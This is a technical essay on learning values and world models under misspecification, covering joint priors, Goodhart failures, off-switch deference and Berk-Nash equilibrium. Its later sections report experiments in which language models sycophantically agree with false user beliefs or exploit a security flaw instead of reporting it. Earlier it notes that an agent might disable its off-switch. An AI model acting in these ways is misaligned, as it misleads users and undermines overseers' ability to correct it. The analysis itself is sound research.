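### The limit on learning values from behaviour

All these examples assume some limit on how people can be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an agent could learn without such an assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. The agent knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and has to work out $p$ and $R$ from this.

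Any reward function can fit an agent's observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that would produce that behaviour from those rewards. Someone who always chooses gin over petrol may want gin and recognize it correctly, or may want petrol and always mistake each for the other. Both explanations predict the same choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Some absurd explanations are very simple given the behaviour, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or that they want only to do whatever they do. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that predicts the same behaviour. A person with rewards $R$ who plans well would act the same way as a person with rewards $-R$ who plans equally badly. Describing the second person takes hardly any more information, since it only adds two minus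 signs.

Critics of the simplicity argument reply that it would also count against physics. A list of everything that happens could always replace the laws of nature, yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding laws. A sensible account of someone's goals and biases may be complicated, but so is their behaviour, and the account might still be the shortest way to generate it. The extra bits needed to describe the minus signs may also matter, because if each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, an explanation 10 bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight.

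These replies weaken Armstrong and Mindermann's claim about simplicity, which is partly supported by qualitative arguments and partly a conjecture. But they do not show that simplicity will find the right answer. The shortest description of a brain might not divide into goals and planning, and which of two explanations is a few bits shorter can depend on the language used to describe them. The replies also do not affect the result that behaviour alone fits every reward function.

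Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Designers could try to give an agent similar assumptions. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah discusses a related proposal to trust what people say about how they want their lives to go. This is a model of human error in which people may be wrong about anything except that. Shah thinks it is better than most models of human error but could still be wrong, though the agent might infer values close enough for a very good future.

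Evidence from inside the brain might narrow the possibilities, but someone would still have to decide which brain states count as goals and which as mistakes. Some values also leave no trace in behaviour, such as concern for a stranger whom nobody's choices affect. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx uses the term "value generalization problem" for the task of predicting the rest of people's values from the few they can demonstrate.

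### Which joint priors make sense

A joint prior is a single probability distribution over pairs of a world model $M$ and a utility function $U$. It can always be written as

$$P(M, U) = P(M)\,P(U \mid M).$$

Designers can replace $P(U \mid M)$ with a single $P(U)$ if all the world models describe outcomes in the same terms and the facts they disagree about provide no evidence about values. The farm example meets both conditions, because every model includes harvests and groundwater, and the probability that a pesticide reaches the groundwater is not evidence of how much people would mind if it did.

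If the models contain different latent variables, each needs its own distribution over utility functions. De Blanc suggests that programmers could define a utility function in one model they understand and have it translated into all the others before the agent starts. A translation can be wrong, as in the corridor example, so the prior should include several translations where the old utility function doesn't determine which one is correct.

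An agent that learns from people also needs world models that include what those people believe and how they make mistakes. It can start by treating a person's beliefs and values as independent, as in the gin example, but it has to let them become dependent as it updates on evidence.

Inferring beliefs and values together clearly helps when the agent can learn about one of them separately, by watching people pursue known goals or by making sure they know the facts. Without such evidence, the agent's conclusion depends heavily on how often it assumes people make mistakes. The probability it assigns to the drinker wanting petrol falls from 90 percent to 50 percent if it allows a 0.9 percent chance of a mistake, and to 4 percent if it allows a 20 percent chance. The agent cannot tell which rate is right from seeing the person drink.

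## Does joint uncertainty over world models and values restore the argument?

An agent can be unsure how the world works as well as what people value. Armstrong suggested something like this in the comments on *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. A reader had objected that the method does not cover causal errors or changes of regime, where optimization alters the relationship between an action and something people care about. Armstrong replied to the point about regimes that an agent will act more conservatively if it expects such changes and includes them in its utility function.

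On the farm, however, the extra uncertainty belongs in the world model, because the agent already rates poisoned groundwater as a disaster.

### The joint formula

An agent with a joint prior $P(M,U)$ over world models and utility functions chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{M,U} P(M,U) \sum_o P(o \mid a, M)\, U(o).$$

The inner sum is the action's expected utility if that pair is right, and the outer sum averages over the pairs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this treatment of world models as the standard recipe for a Bayesian agent, which mixes many possible environments, reweights them as observations come in, and plans optimally within the mixture.

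If the joint prior is correct, the agent's chosen action has the highest expected utility available and is worth on average what the agent predicts. This also rules out systematic losses from model exploitation, because a correct joint prior gives the right probability to every way the forecast might be wrong. Demski points out in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that this assumes someone has already modelled the possibilities well enough.

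It matters whose beliefs the word "correct" refers to. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) evaluates agents with a similar average, taken over how the world works, what state it is in and what people want. The average uses the probabilities of the designer or a third party, because a prior that designers build into an agent is part of what needs evaluating. If it used the agent's own prior, an agent that maximizes expected utility under that prior would get the highest possible score, whatever the prior contained.

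### A second world model for the farm

Say the agent gives a probability $q$ to a second world model, in which plan *b* has its real risk of 0.30, and $1-q$ to the original one, in which the risk is 0.01. It considers $U_1$ and $U_2$ equally likely, so the average utility is 5.5 for an ordinary harvest, 9 for a bigger one and −90 for poisoned groundwater. Plan *b* is then worth

$$9 - 99\,(0.01 + 0.29q) = 8.01 - 28.71q.$$

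Plan *a* is worth 5.5, so the agent prefers it once $q$ exceeds about 0.087. Assigning 9 percent probability to the true model is enough to prevent a failure that no distribution over $U_1$ and $U_2$ could prevent. This small probability suffices because plan *b* is worth only 2.51 more than plan *a* if the original model is right, but 26.2 less if the second is right.

The agent now considers plan *c*, which is to spray a different new pesticide. Both world models give it a 0.005 probability of poisoning the groundwater, but the real probability is 0.40.

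| | Original model | Second model | Mixture at $q = 0.2$ | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan *a* | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Plan *b* | 8.0 | −20.7 | 2.3 | −20.7 |
| Plan *c* | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | −30.6 |

At $q = 0.2$, the agent rejects plan *b* and takes plan *c*, expecting 8.5 but getting −30.6. It would do the same at any value of $q$, because plan *b* is never worth more than 8.01. This is the same problem as when all the utility functions agree, except that here the world models agree too.

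The second world model can even make the result worse. Suppose both models put plan *c*'s risk at 0.015, so that plan *c* seems to be worth 7.5. An agent certain of the original model would then choose plan *b* and get −20.7. An agent with $q = 0.2$ would have more accurate beliefs about plan *b* and avoid it, but would choose plan *c* instead and get −30.6.

### Why a broad prior might be enough

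The farm has only two world models, and a serious attempt would use many more. If their errors are independent, a fairly small number can protect against a very large search. For example, take eleven equally weighted models, each with a 10 percent chance of putting a dangerous plan's risk at 0.01 when it is really 0.30. A single model with the right figure has a weight of 9.1 percent, just enough to stop a plan like *b*. Such a plan gets through only if all eleven models are wrong, which happens once in a hundred billion cases. An agent that examined a million dangerous plans would almost certainly reject them all. (It would also reject many good ones. If each model raises a false alarm about 10 percent of harmless plans, only 31 percent of harmless plans get past all eleven.)

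The weights don't have to be accurate either. Armstrong makes this point about values in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). In the post's model, misestimating how many variables matter only rescales parts of the utility function, which tends to do little harm, but omitting a variable or miscategorizing it can be ruinous. On the farm, any $q$ from 0.09 to 1 leads to the same choice between plans *a* and *b*.

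Joint uncertainty also gives the agent a reason to run tests. At $q = 0.05$, the agent prefers plan *b*, which has an expected value of 6.57. If a trial could establish which world model was right, the agent would take plan *b* in the 95 percent of cases where the original model was right and plan *a* in the rest, for an expected value of 7.88. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1.31 in expected value to run the trial. An agent certain of the original model would expect no gain from it.

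The agent may defer to people for the same reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a robot that a person can switch off, and attributes the robot's incentive to accept correction to its uncertainty about its own utility function. On the farm, the relevant uncertainty is about groundwater. If the farmer knows the local soil and will veto plan *b* exactly when the second world model is right, letting the farmer decide is worth the same 7.88 as the trial.

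But the agent has to believe that the farmer knows something. If it thought the farmer vetoed half of all plans regardless of the soil, deferring would be worth 6.04, and the agent would do better to go ahead with plan *b*. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise makes deference depend on the agent's belief that people know the utility function, which is a belief about the world. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that an agent has less incentive to defer when it is too certain of what a person wants and regards that person as irrational. In the original game, the person is also the agent's only source of information about the objective. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that an agent with other sources might disable its switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

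One commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues that mixtures help against causal errors in particular, such as pursuing something that merely accompanies the goal. Suppose an AI gives equal weight to two accounts of what people want, one that counts only endorphins in the brain and one that requires real satisfaction with life. Giving people satisfying lives does reasonably well on both accounts, because such lives also involve endorphins, while drugging rats does well only on the first. The commenter expects that acting on the correct causal structure will raise all the candidate measures more often than acting on an incorrect one.

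Another commenter proposes that, before carrying out an unusual plan, the agent try to construct a new hypothesis that fits most or all of the evidence and under which the plan ends in disaster. For plan *c*, it might find that the pesticide breaks down into something that moves easily through soil. If it gave a probability $r$ to a world model with the real risk of 0.40, plan *c* would be worth $8.505 - 39.105r$, and the agent would prefer plan *a* once $r$ exceeded 7.7 percent. This check takes much less work than imagining every possible danger in advance, because the agent looks only for dangers in the plan it is about to carry out.

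Armstrong's own argument is more general. Designers who prefer another decision rule to a Bayesian mixture should have a reason to think the mixture will go wrong. Once they can describe the problem, they can ask how bad it is and how much they would give up to avoid it, and use the answers to improve the mixture. Applied to world models, this means that anyone who points out that plan *c* is dangerous has supplied the missing hypothesis. Armstrong calls the argument "not fully proven", and it applies to flaws that someone has noticed or at least suspects. He accepts in the same post that Goodhart failures will remain if the designers miss a key variable.

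### Why the error might only move

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* starts from the intuition that if a roughly correct utility function is unsafe to optimize, an average of many such functions is unsafe too, because it is also only roughly correct. The average may withstand more optimization before it breaks down, but Demski sees this as only a difference of degree.

The joint formula makes this intuition exact for a single decision. If the probabilities of the utility functions don't depend on the world model, the agent chooses as it would with one averaged forecast and one averaged utility function. At $q = 0.2$, the averaged forecast gives plan *b* a risk of 6.8 percent, which is still wrong but is above the 3.5 percent at which the agent switches to plan *a*. For plan *c*, both world models forecast a risk of 0.5 percent, so the averaged forecast is also 0.5 percent and is just as wrong.

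Demski also argues that the incentive to hedge is weak. A hypothesis's weight determines how much the agent will lose under that hypothesis in order to gain under the others, but it does not guarantee that any resources go towards satisfying that hypothesis. An agent with $q = 0.05$ has the right model of plan *b* on its list, yet it will accept a loss of up to 19 units under that model for each unit it gains under the original one. It therefore takes plan *b*. Demski's example for values is an AI that is evenly split between wanting paperclips and wanting staples. It may look for an object that serves as both, but if such objects are less efficient to make, it will produce only paperclips or only staples. In reply to the defence based on causal structure, Demski therefore says that without further assumptions about how an agent's hypotheses relate, uncertainty does not push it to satisfy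 all of them.

In the comments, a reader argues that asking questions will solve this problem. If even one plausible utility function gives a plan a very low score, the agent has much to gain by seeking clarification first. It should therefore settle on plans that score well under every hypothesis, which will mostly resemble the plans people have given feedback on. Demski agrees that this describes a moderately intelligent system but doubts that it holds under strong optimization. An agent has limited resources for investigation, and at some point no available evidence may distinguish the remaining hypotheses. The agent will then optimize whatever mixture of them is left. Unfamiliar plans also far outnumber familiar ones, and their scores vary more across the hypotheses, so a wide search is likely to find strange plans with very high average scores.

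Plan *c* is a harder case for the reader's argument because both world models make the same error about it. An agent has the least reason to test or to ask when all its world models share an error. The agent would consider a trial of plan *b* worthless because no result could change its choice, and it would consider a trial of plan *c* equally worthless because both models predict the same results. If the farmer could veto plan *c*, the agent would calculate that it would lose 3.0 from a veto whichever model was right.

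### Calibration

A mixture's mistakes might still show up in its record. If plans scored above 0.99 have turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner will lower its estimates for such plans, and it might then prefer plans scored around 0.989. Demski uses this example to show why calibration may require something other than Bayesian updating. The correction applies to the agent's final scores, and is hard to express as a hypothesis about the world that the mixture could include and give more weight. Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical and other claims, has good calibration properties but no satisfactory Bayesian treatment so far.

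This would help the agent on the farm if it had already tried many plans it expected to be worth about 8.5. If those plans had turned out to be worth 5 on average, a calibrated agent would value plan *c* at about 5 and stay with plan *a*, without learning what was wrong with the pesticide. But it would need to have survived the earlier failures, and calibration does little to protect it from plans unlike those it has tried.

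### Defining the truth into the set

Armstrong replied to Demski with three points. In the first, he conceded that realizability is necessary but claimed that designers can secure it by construction for values. His research programme defines the desired utility function as the output of a process that starts from observations of people and some assumptions about how to interpret them. Whatever the process produces is correct by definition, so a large enough set of candidate utility functions must contain it. Demski was not convinced that this is the most robust approach, partly because designers may have to do without such an enormous set and partly because people don't have an exact utility function.

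Even if this works for values, it doesn't work for world models. People have some freedom to decide what counts as their correct utility function, but what a pesticide does to groundwater doesn't depend on what they decide. Marklund and colleagues make a similar distinction. They assume that designers could write down their preferences given enough time, so designers are uncertain about them only because they haven't yet done the work. Designers can be uncertain about the world for the same reason, but they may also not know the facts.

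Armstrong's second reply is that people's preferences about how to handle future problems are conditional, so designers don't need to foresee every problem, only to build something that will recognize a problem when it arises. This could help a good deal with problems that develop slowly, such as a gradual decline in soil worms. It is less useful when the first clear sign is that the groundwater is already poisoned.

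The third reply is that steep losses let a hypothesis with a small weight influence the decision. This applies well to world models too, since steep losses allowed a 9 percent probability to stop plan *b*. But it works only if one of the agent's world models predicts the loss, and none does for plan *c*.

### An agent inside the world

AIXI considers so many world models that the true one is bound to be among them if the environment is computable, but no computer could run AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a real agent cannot do the same because it is part of the world it models. It is smaller than that world, so it can't store an accurate and detailed model of the whole, let alone many alternatives. A complete model would also have to include the agent and all its reasoning about the model. The true universe is therefore missing from the agent's hypotheses, and the theoretical guarantees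 that depend on its presence no longer apply.

This is a strong argument against realizability in the strict sense, but a farmer doesn't need a model of every atom. A simple model that gave the right probability of poisoned groundwater for every plan would rank all the farm's plans correctly. The definition of misspecification in *Epistemic Traps* (2026) leaves room for near misses in a similar way. It counts a set of world models as misspecified only if the true process lies outside the set's closure, which means that models in the set cannot come arbitrarily close to it. (Learning from experience has its own difficulties when the set is misspecified, since the evidence can then only favour whichever wrong models fit it best.)

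The argument from embeddedness shows that the guarantee is unavailable, but not how much the agent will lose, which depends on where the omissions are. The *AISC team report* gives a reason to expect them where they do harm: the best-looking actions usually lie where designers have less data. World models fitted to the same records will tend to be accurate about familiar pesticides. For unfamiliar ones, their predictions depend on whatever assumptions their designers made, and designers who learned from the same textbook are likely to make the same assumptions.

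### What the agent needs in order to avoid disaster

Nobody can check that an entire joint prior is correct, but much less may be enough to avoid a disaster. Three conditions are relevant: the true pair of world model and utility function is in the set, that pair has enough weight, and the search finds no error shared by all the world models with substantial weight. People on both sides of the dispute sometimes fail to distinguish these conditions.

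Including the true world model among an agent's hypotheses helps little if the agent doesn't give it enough weight. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) assumes that the agent's mixture includes the true environment, but notes that the agent's default policy is still optimal for the mixture rather than for that environment.

How much weight is enough depends on the stakes. Let $w$ be the weight of the true pair, $L$ the real loss from choosing some plan instead of the best one, and $G$ the average advantage that the other pairs predict for that plan. The agent makes the mistake only if $wL \le (1-w)G$, so

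$$L \le \frac{1-w}{w}\, G.$$

With a weight of 0.2, the agent can lose at most four times the gain under the other pairs, and with a weight of 0.01, at most 99 times. If all the pairs have equally large gains and losses at stake, the limit is useful only when $w$ is more than one half, which is Demski's rough threshold. If gains under the wrong pairs can only be modest and the real losses are steep, a much smaller weight is enough, as Armstrong says. Demski and Armstrong disagree about how values and plans are likely to be shaped, and the inequality is compatible with both positions. A wider search can weaken the protection, because it may find plans for which $G$ is larger.

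If the truth is in the set with enough weight, the world models with enough weight cannot all share an error, because the true one has none. The condition about shared errors therefore matters most when the truth is missing or has very little weight. It can also hold without realizability. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* observes that people's actual preferences need not be among the agent's hypotheses if every plan those preferences would rule out is also ruled out by some hypothesis. Similarly, for every disastrous plan the search might choose, at least one world model with enough weight must predict the disaster, though the models could be wrong about everything else. This is a far more realistic aim than including the truth. The farm's two models meet it for plan *b* but not for plan *c*.

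Whether a set of models meets this condition also depends on how many plans the agent searches. Take the eleven models again, but suppose one in every thousand dangerous plans works through a mechanism that none of them includes. An agent that considers ten dangerous plans has about a 1 percent chance of finding one of these, while an agent that considers a million will find about a thousand. Adding more models of the same sort won't reduce that number. The agent will choose one of these plans unless a safe plan looks better than all of them.

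### Differences of degree and differences of kind

Much of the dispute is about degree. More varied world models, more weight on pessimistic ones, tests that are easier to run, and a narrower search all reduce the expected harm, and Demski's intuition about quantity and quality is no reason to dismiss these gains. The *AISC team report* expresses hope for the same kind of improvement, on the grounds that an agent with an estimated distribution has a smaller gap to bridge than one with a crude proxy.

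The size of the gain depends on how much error the models have in common. When an agent averages $J$ equally weighted world models, the variance of its prediction error is

$$s_{\text{shared}}^2 + \frac{s_{\text{own}}^2}{J},$$

where the second term covers errors that are independent between models. Let the total variance for a single model be 1, and let the agent choose among a million equally good plans with perfect knowledge of values. With one model, the expected error in the winning plan's estimate is 4.9. With a hundred models that share no error, it falls to 0.5. If they share a tenth of the variance, it falls to 1.6, and no number of additional models can bring it below 1.5. How much error real models share is an empirical question, which experiments with ensembles can help to answer.

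A joint prior can accommodate adversaries if the agent's options include choosing at random and one of its world models describes an enemy who predicts its habits, so the difficulty is again having the right hypothesis. Armstrong admits in the comments on *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* that the method doesn't really deal with adversaries. In principle a world model can include other agents, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that specifying their policies turns a multi-agent situation into an ordinary single-agent environment. But an opponent's policy may depend on what the agent will do. A comment on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* gives the example of an enemy who lays landmines where a vehicle is most likely to go. Suppose there are two roads and one mine. A driver who thinks both roads equally dangerous and always breaks ties to the left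 will hit the mine every time if the enemy knows this habit, while a driver who tosses a coin will hit it half the time. Demski similarly argues that adversarial failures seem to require randomized choices.

Omitting a hypothesis is a different kind of error from weighting hypotheses badly. No change to $q$ can make plan *c* look dangerous, because neither world model includes the danger. Neth makes a similar point about values, that even a set of proxies can miss features that matter if nobody can measure them. Neth also notes that the same result holds for omitted features when the agent is uncertain about the consequences, if each feature is read as its expected value.

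The agent could try to allow for omissions by being uncertain about its joint prior as well. The *AISC team report* considers this and concludes that each new level brings a Goodhart problem of its own, since the agent would have to estimate the higher-level distribution too. Its contributors suspect that further levels don't help, because an agent that could improve its beliefs in this way must have done a poor job of stating them in the first place. The mathematics supports them for a single decision. If the agent gives probabilities $\lambda_k$ to several joint priors $P_k$, the result is

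$$P(M,U) = \sum_k \lambda_k P_k(M,U),$$

which is just another joint prior. It helps if one of the $P_k$ includes a world model that the others lack. If every world model in every $P_k$ gives plan *c* a risk of 0.005, the combined prior gives it a risk of 0.005 too.

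## Does experience correct a wrong set of world models?

An agent that sprays a dangerous pesticide will usually see some of the damage and use Bayes' law to shift probability towards the world models that predicted it. If all its world models are wrong, the evidence can only shift probability from one wrong model to another. The agent may end up with a model that is accurate enough to act on, or become certain of one that leads it to continue with a bad plan.

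### Where beliefs settle when no hypothesis is true

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly a hypothesis predicts the data that the world really produces. For each possible observation, it takes the logarithm of the real probability divided by the probability under the hypothesis, and it averages these logarithms using the real probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q_\theta) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\ln\frac{Q(y)}{Q_\theta(y)}.$$

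Here $Q(y)$ is the real probability of observation $y$, and $Q_\theta(y)$ is its probability under hypothesis $\theta$. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis gets every probability right, and infinite if it rules out something that can happen.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that even when every hypothesis under consideration is false, the posterior is eventually confined to a particular set of them. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give the modern statement that this set contains the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. For example, if a coin is fair but an agent considers only the values 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for the chance of heads, the agent will eventually become certain of 0.6. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional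 Bayesian Statistics*, extend the result to models that a finite list of parameters cannot describe.

The agent's beliefs may never settle on one model in this set. If the agent considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the fair coin's probability of heads, both fit equally well, and it will swing forever between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other. When one hypothesis fits better, the odds against the others grow exponentially with the amount of data. As the agent learns, its belief concentrates on fewer world models, so a broad prior protects it less and less.

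The theorem is partly reassuring, because hypotheses that treat a fairly common event as almost impossible lose weight quickly. If the real risk of poisoned groundwater is 10 percent, the divergence is 0.037 for a hypothesis of 20 percent and 0.144 for a hypothesis of 1 percent. The agent therefore settles on 20 percent, although 1 percent is slightly closer to 10 percent.

But the divergence does not reflect how much each error matters to people. Suppose the agent has used a new pesticide on thousands of separate plots and recorded the harvest and the groundwater in each. The real risk of poisoning the groundwater is 5 percent, which is high enough that the familiar pesticide would be better. One world model predicts harvests correctly but puts the risk at 1 percent. The other has the right risk but expects harvests half a standard deviation too low. The first model's divergence is 0.041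 and the second's is 0.125, so the agent becomes certain that the risk is 1 percent. It keeps using the new pesticide, even though this poisons the groundwater in 5 percent of plots.

Misspecification can also nearly eliminate value uncertainty. In the gin example, the agent that assumed people know what they are drinking was 90 percent sure after one glass that the person wanted petrol. A second glass would raise this to 99.99 percent, because wanting petrol is the only explanation its world models allow.

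### What the agent learns when one hypothesis is true

If realizability holds, the agent's predictions about the actions it keeps taking become accurate. Its predictions about other actions may stay wrong, because it has no data on them. Economists call such a stable situation a self-confirming equilibrium.

For example, the agent might give a probability of 0.2 to the world model in which plan *b* has a risk of 0.30, when the risk is really 0.01. It then estimates that plan *b* is worth 2.3 and plan *a* 5.5. If it looks only one season ahead, it will choose plan *a* every year, correctly predict an ordinary harvest, and never discover that plan *b* is worth 8.0.

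This is an error of excessive caution. Model exploitation is the opposite error, and it is easier to correct because the agent tries the plans it overrates. So if the truth is among the agent's hypotheses and the agent can survive its early mistakes, experience should correct many of the errors that cause Goodhart failures. If none of its hypotheses is true, the agent can keep choosing an overrated plan even with unlimited data about it.

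### Berk-Nash equilibrium

An agent's beliefs determine its actions, its actions determine what data it gets, and the data determine its beliefs. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) describe where this loop can come to rest. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the share of the time that the agent takes action $a$. The hypotheses that best fit the resulting data are

$$\Theta(\sigma) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)\big).$$

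A pattern of behaviour $\sigma$ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief that gives probability only to hypotheses in $\Theta(\sigma)$ and under which every action the agent uses has the highest expected utility. The belief only has to be the best available fit to the data that the behaviour produces, whereas a Nash equilibrium would require it to be correct. An action that the agent never takes has a weight of zero in the sum, so mistakes about it don't count against a hypothesis.

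Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the concept to settings where actions change the state of the world, such as when a pesticide leaves a field barren.

Suppose the agent on the farm has two treatments for a crop disease. The familiar one works in 60 percent of seasons and the new one in 80 percent. The agent wrongly assumes that the disease has two strains and that each treatment kills only the strain that the other misses. In all its hypotheses, therefore, the new treatment works with probability $1-\theta$ if the familiar one works with probability $\theta$. No value of $\theta$ matches both real success rates.

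If the agent starts with the familiar treatment, it sees a success rate of 60 percent and infers that the new treatment would work only 40 percent of the time, so it never switches. It would also have stayed with the new treatment if it had started there, so both choices are equilibria.

Occasional experiments may not help. The best-fitting $\theta$ is the average of 0.6 and 0.2, weighted by how often the agent uses each treatment. (The 0.2 is the failure rate of the new treatment, which the agent reads as the familiar one's success rate.)

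| Share of seasons with the familiar treatment | Estimated success, familiar | Estimated success, new | Treatment the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 40% | Familiar |
| 90% | 56% | 44% | Familiar |
| 75% | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | New |
| 0% | 20% | 80% | New |

If someone forced the agent to use the new treatment in 10 percent of seasons, it would see an 80 percent success rate in those seasons but still estimate the rate at 44 percent, because the other 90 percent of the data pull the shared parameter the other way. Esponda and Pouzo stress that persistent experiments would cure an ordinary failure to explore, but not this error.

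In one example, a misspecified agent never settles on a single action. A monopolist can charge 2 and sell 34 units on average, for a revenue of 68, or charge 10 and sell 2, for a revenue of 20. It assumes that demand follows a straight line, but none of the lines it considers fits both points. If it always charged 2, the best-fitting line would predict a revenue of 100 at the higher price, and if it always charged 10, the lower price would look better. In the only equilibrium, it charges 10 one time in 36, each time expecting about 67 and getting about 20. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) proves that, under two technical assumptions, the frequencies with which a learner takes its two available actions always converge to some Berk-Nash equilibrium.

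### Learning that makes choices worse

Learning can also move a misspecified agent from a good action to a bad one. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study a person who overestimates their own ability and is certain of that estimate. When results disappoint, the person blames something else, such as their teammates. The person then takes more control of the work, which makes the team perform worse, and concludes that the teammates are even less capable than previously thought.

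In the simplest version of the model, average output is

$$a + \varphi - L(e - \varphi),$$

where $a$ is ability, $\varphi$ is an unknown feature of the situation, $e$ is the action and $L$ is the loss from an action that doesn't match $\varphi$. Heidhues and colleagues note that $a$ can stand for anything the agent is stubbornly optimistic about. On the farm, it could be the quality of the seed, with $\varphi$ as the fertility of the soil and $e$ as a dose of fertilizer that ought to match it.

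Suppose the agent is certain that the seed is one unit better than it is, but begins with the right belief about the soil and the right dose. If the loss is proportional to the mismatch, its beliefs end up as follows.

| Loss per unit of mismatch | Error about the soil if the dose is fixed | Error about the soil if the agent adjusts the dose | Harvest lost by adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
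| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 10 | 9 |

If the dose is fixed, the agent becomes somewhat too pessimistic about the soil, but this doesn't reduce the harvest. If the agent can adjust the dose as it learns, each adjustment lowers the harvest, which it takes as further evidence of poor soil. The agent ends up further from the right dose when the harvest depends more strongly on the dose, because only very poor soil could explain such bad harvests.

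An agent that underrates its seed by one unit does much less damage. If it raises its estimate of the soil too far, the mismatched dose lowers the harvest and brings the estimate back down. Even with a loss of 0.9 per unit, it loses only 0.47. Optimistic errors, which cause model exploitation, are therefore more dangerous in this model.

There is some evidence that people learn this way. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (Götte and Kozakiewicz, 2022) reports that overconfident laboratory participants repeatedly chose suboptimal actions, misread the results and formed increasingly mistaken beliefs.

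### Applying the theory to language models

*Epistemic Traps* uses Berk-Nash theory to explain why language models persist in sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination and deception. Its model of sycophancy has the same structure as the two crop treatments. The AI can agree with a user's false belief or correct it. It assumes that agreement earns approval with some probability $\theta$ and correction with probability $1-\theta$.

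Let $p_S$ be the real chance that agreement wins approval, and $p_H$ the real chance that honesty does. An agent with correct beliefs would be honest whenever $p_H > p_S$. If $p_H > 0.5 > p_S$, honesty is the only behaviour that can persist for the misspecified agent. If both chances are above one half, it can get stuck on either action. If both are below one half, whichever action it takes does badly and makes the other look better, so it keeps switching.

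The experimenters tested these predictions on six models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano. Each model saw questions from a user with a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and chose whether to agree with the user or correct them. It then received a random score of 0 or 1, with probabilities set by the experimenters. They used a 10-by-10 grid of values for $p_S$ and $p_H$, with 10 runs of 50 steps per pair of values. The prompt contained the last 10 choices and scores, and the models' weights did not change. This experiment and a second one included more than 30,000 runs in total.

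The results broadly matched the theory. The median rate of agreement over the last 10 steps was near zero when only honesty earned high rewards, and the models agreed almost all the time when only agreement did. Results varied widely between runs when both actions earned high rewards, and the models switched between actions most often when both earned poor rewards.

The second experiment gave models a choice between reporting a security flaw for a guaranteed 10 points and exploiting it for 100 points, or −100 if caught. Exploiting has the higher expected score only if the chance of being caught is below (100 − 10)/200 = 45 percent. The experimenters raised the real chance from 0 to 100 percent in 11 steps and gave each model one of three system prompts. Models with an "overconfident" prompt exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when they were always caught. Those with a "pessimistic"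 prompt almost never did, even when there was no chance of being caught. The third prompt told models to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10 and 60 percent. These models exploited the flaw less as the risk rose, but often kept exploiting it when the risk was above 45 percent.

*Epistemic Traps* concludes that safety depends more on an agent's prior beliefs than on the real risks. The second experiment is weak evidence for this. The overconfident prompt told the model that it estimated the risk at below 10 percent and rarely updated this belief, "even after failures", so a model that ignored its failures was following instructions. The pessimistic prompt also said that safety was the model's highest priority, which changed its intended values as well as its beliefs. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of a wrong world model from those of a different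 utility function.

The sycophancy experiment is more informative, because its prompt was close to neutral and told the models to look at what had earned a reward. But a much simpler rule, repeating an action after a reward of 1 and switching after a reward of 0, would produce a similar pattern. An agent following this rule would switch 80 percent of the time if both actions earned a reward 20 percent of the time, and 20 percent of the time if both earned one 80 percent of the time. If honesty were rewarded 90 percent of the time and agreement 10 percent, the agent would be honest in 90 percent of steps. A correctly specified learner could also get stuck, because after ten steps with one action it would have no record of the other.

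The results show that these models can keep using a losing strategy when a prompt fixes their beliefs, and that a short record of rewards does not reliably lead them to the better action. To show that a mistaken world model caused this, an experiment would also need to measure what the models predicted for each action and test whether those predictions explained their choices better than simple rules do.

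### How an agent can discover that its models are wrong

The theory of Berk-Nash equilibrium understates what a careful agent can learn from experience. Esponda and Pouzo point out that it takes the agent's set of models as given and assumes that the agent never suspects they are all wrong. Bayesian updating only compares the models with one another, so it can't reveal that even the best one fits badly. But an agent can check the fit separately by comparing its predictions with what happened.

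Such a check would easily catch some of the errors above. The agent that puts the risk of poisoning at 1 percent expects about 10 poisoned plots in every 1,000 but finds about 50. If its model were right, the chance of finding so many would be less than one in a billion billion. The monopolist could also notice that the higher price always sells about 2 units, not the predicted 6.7.

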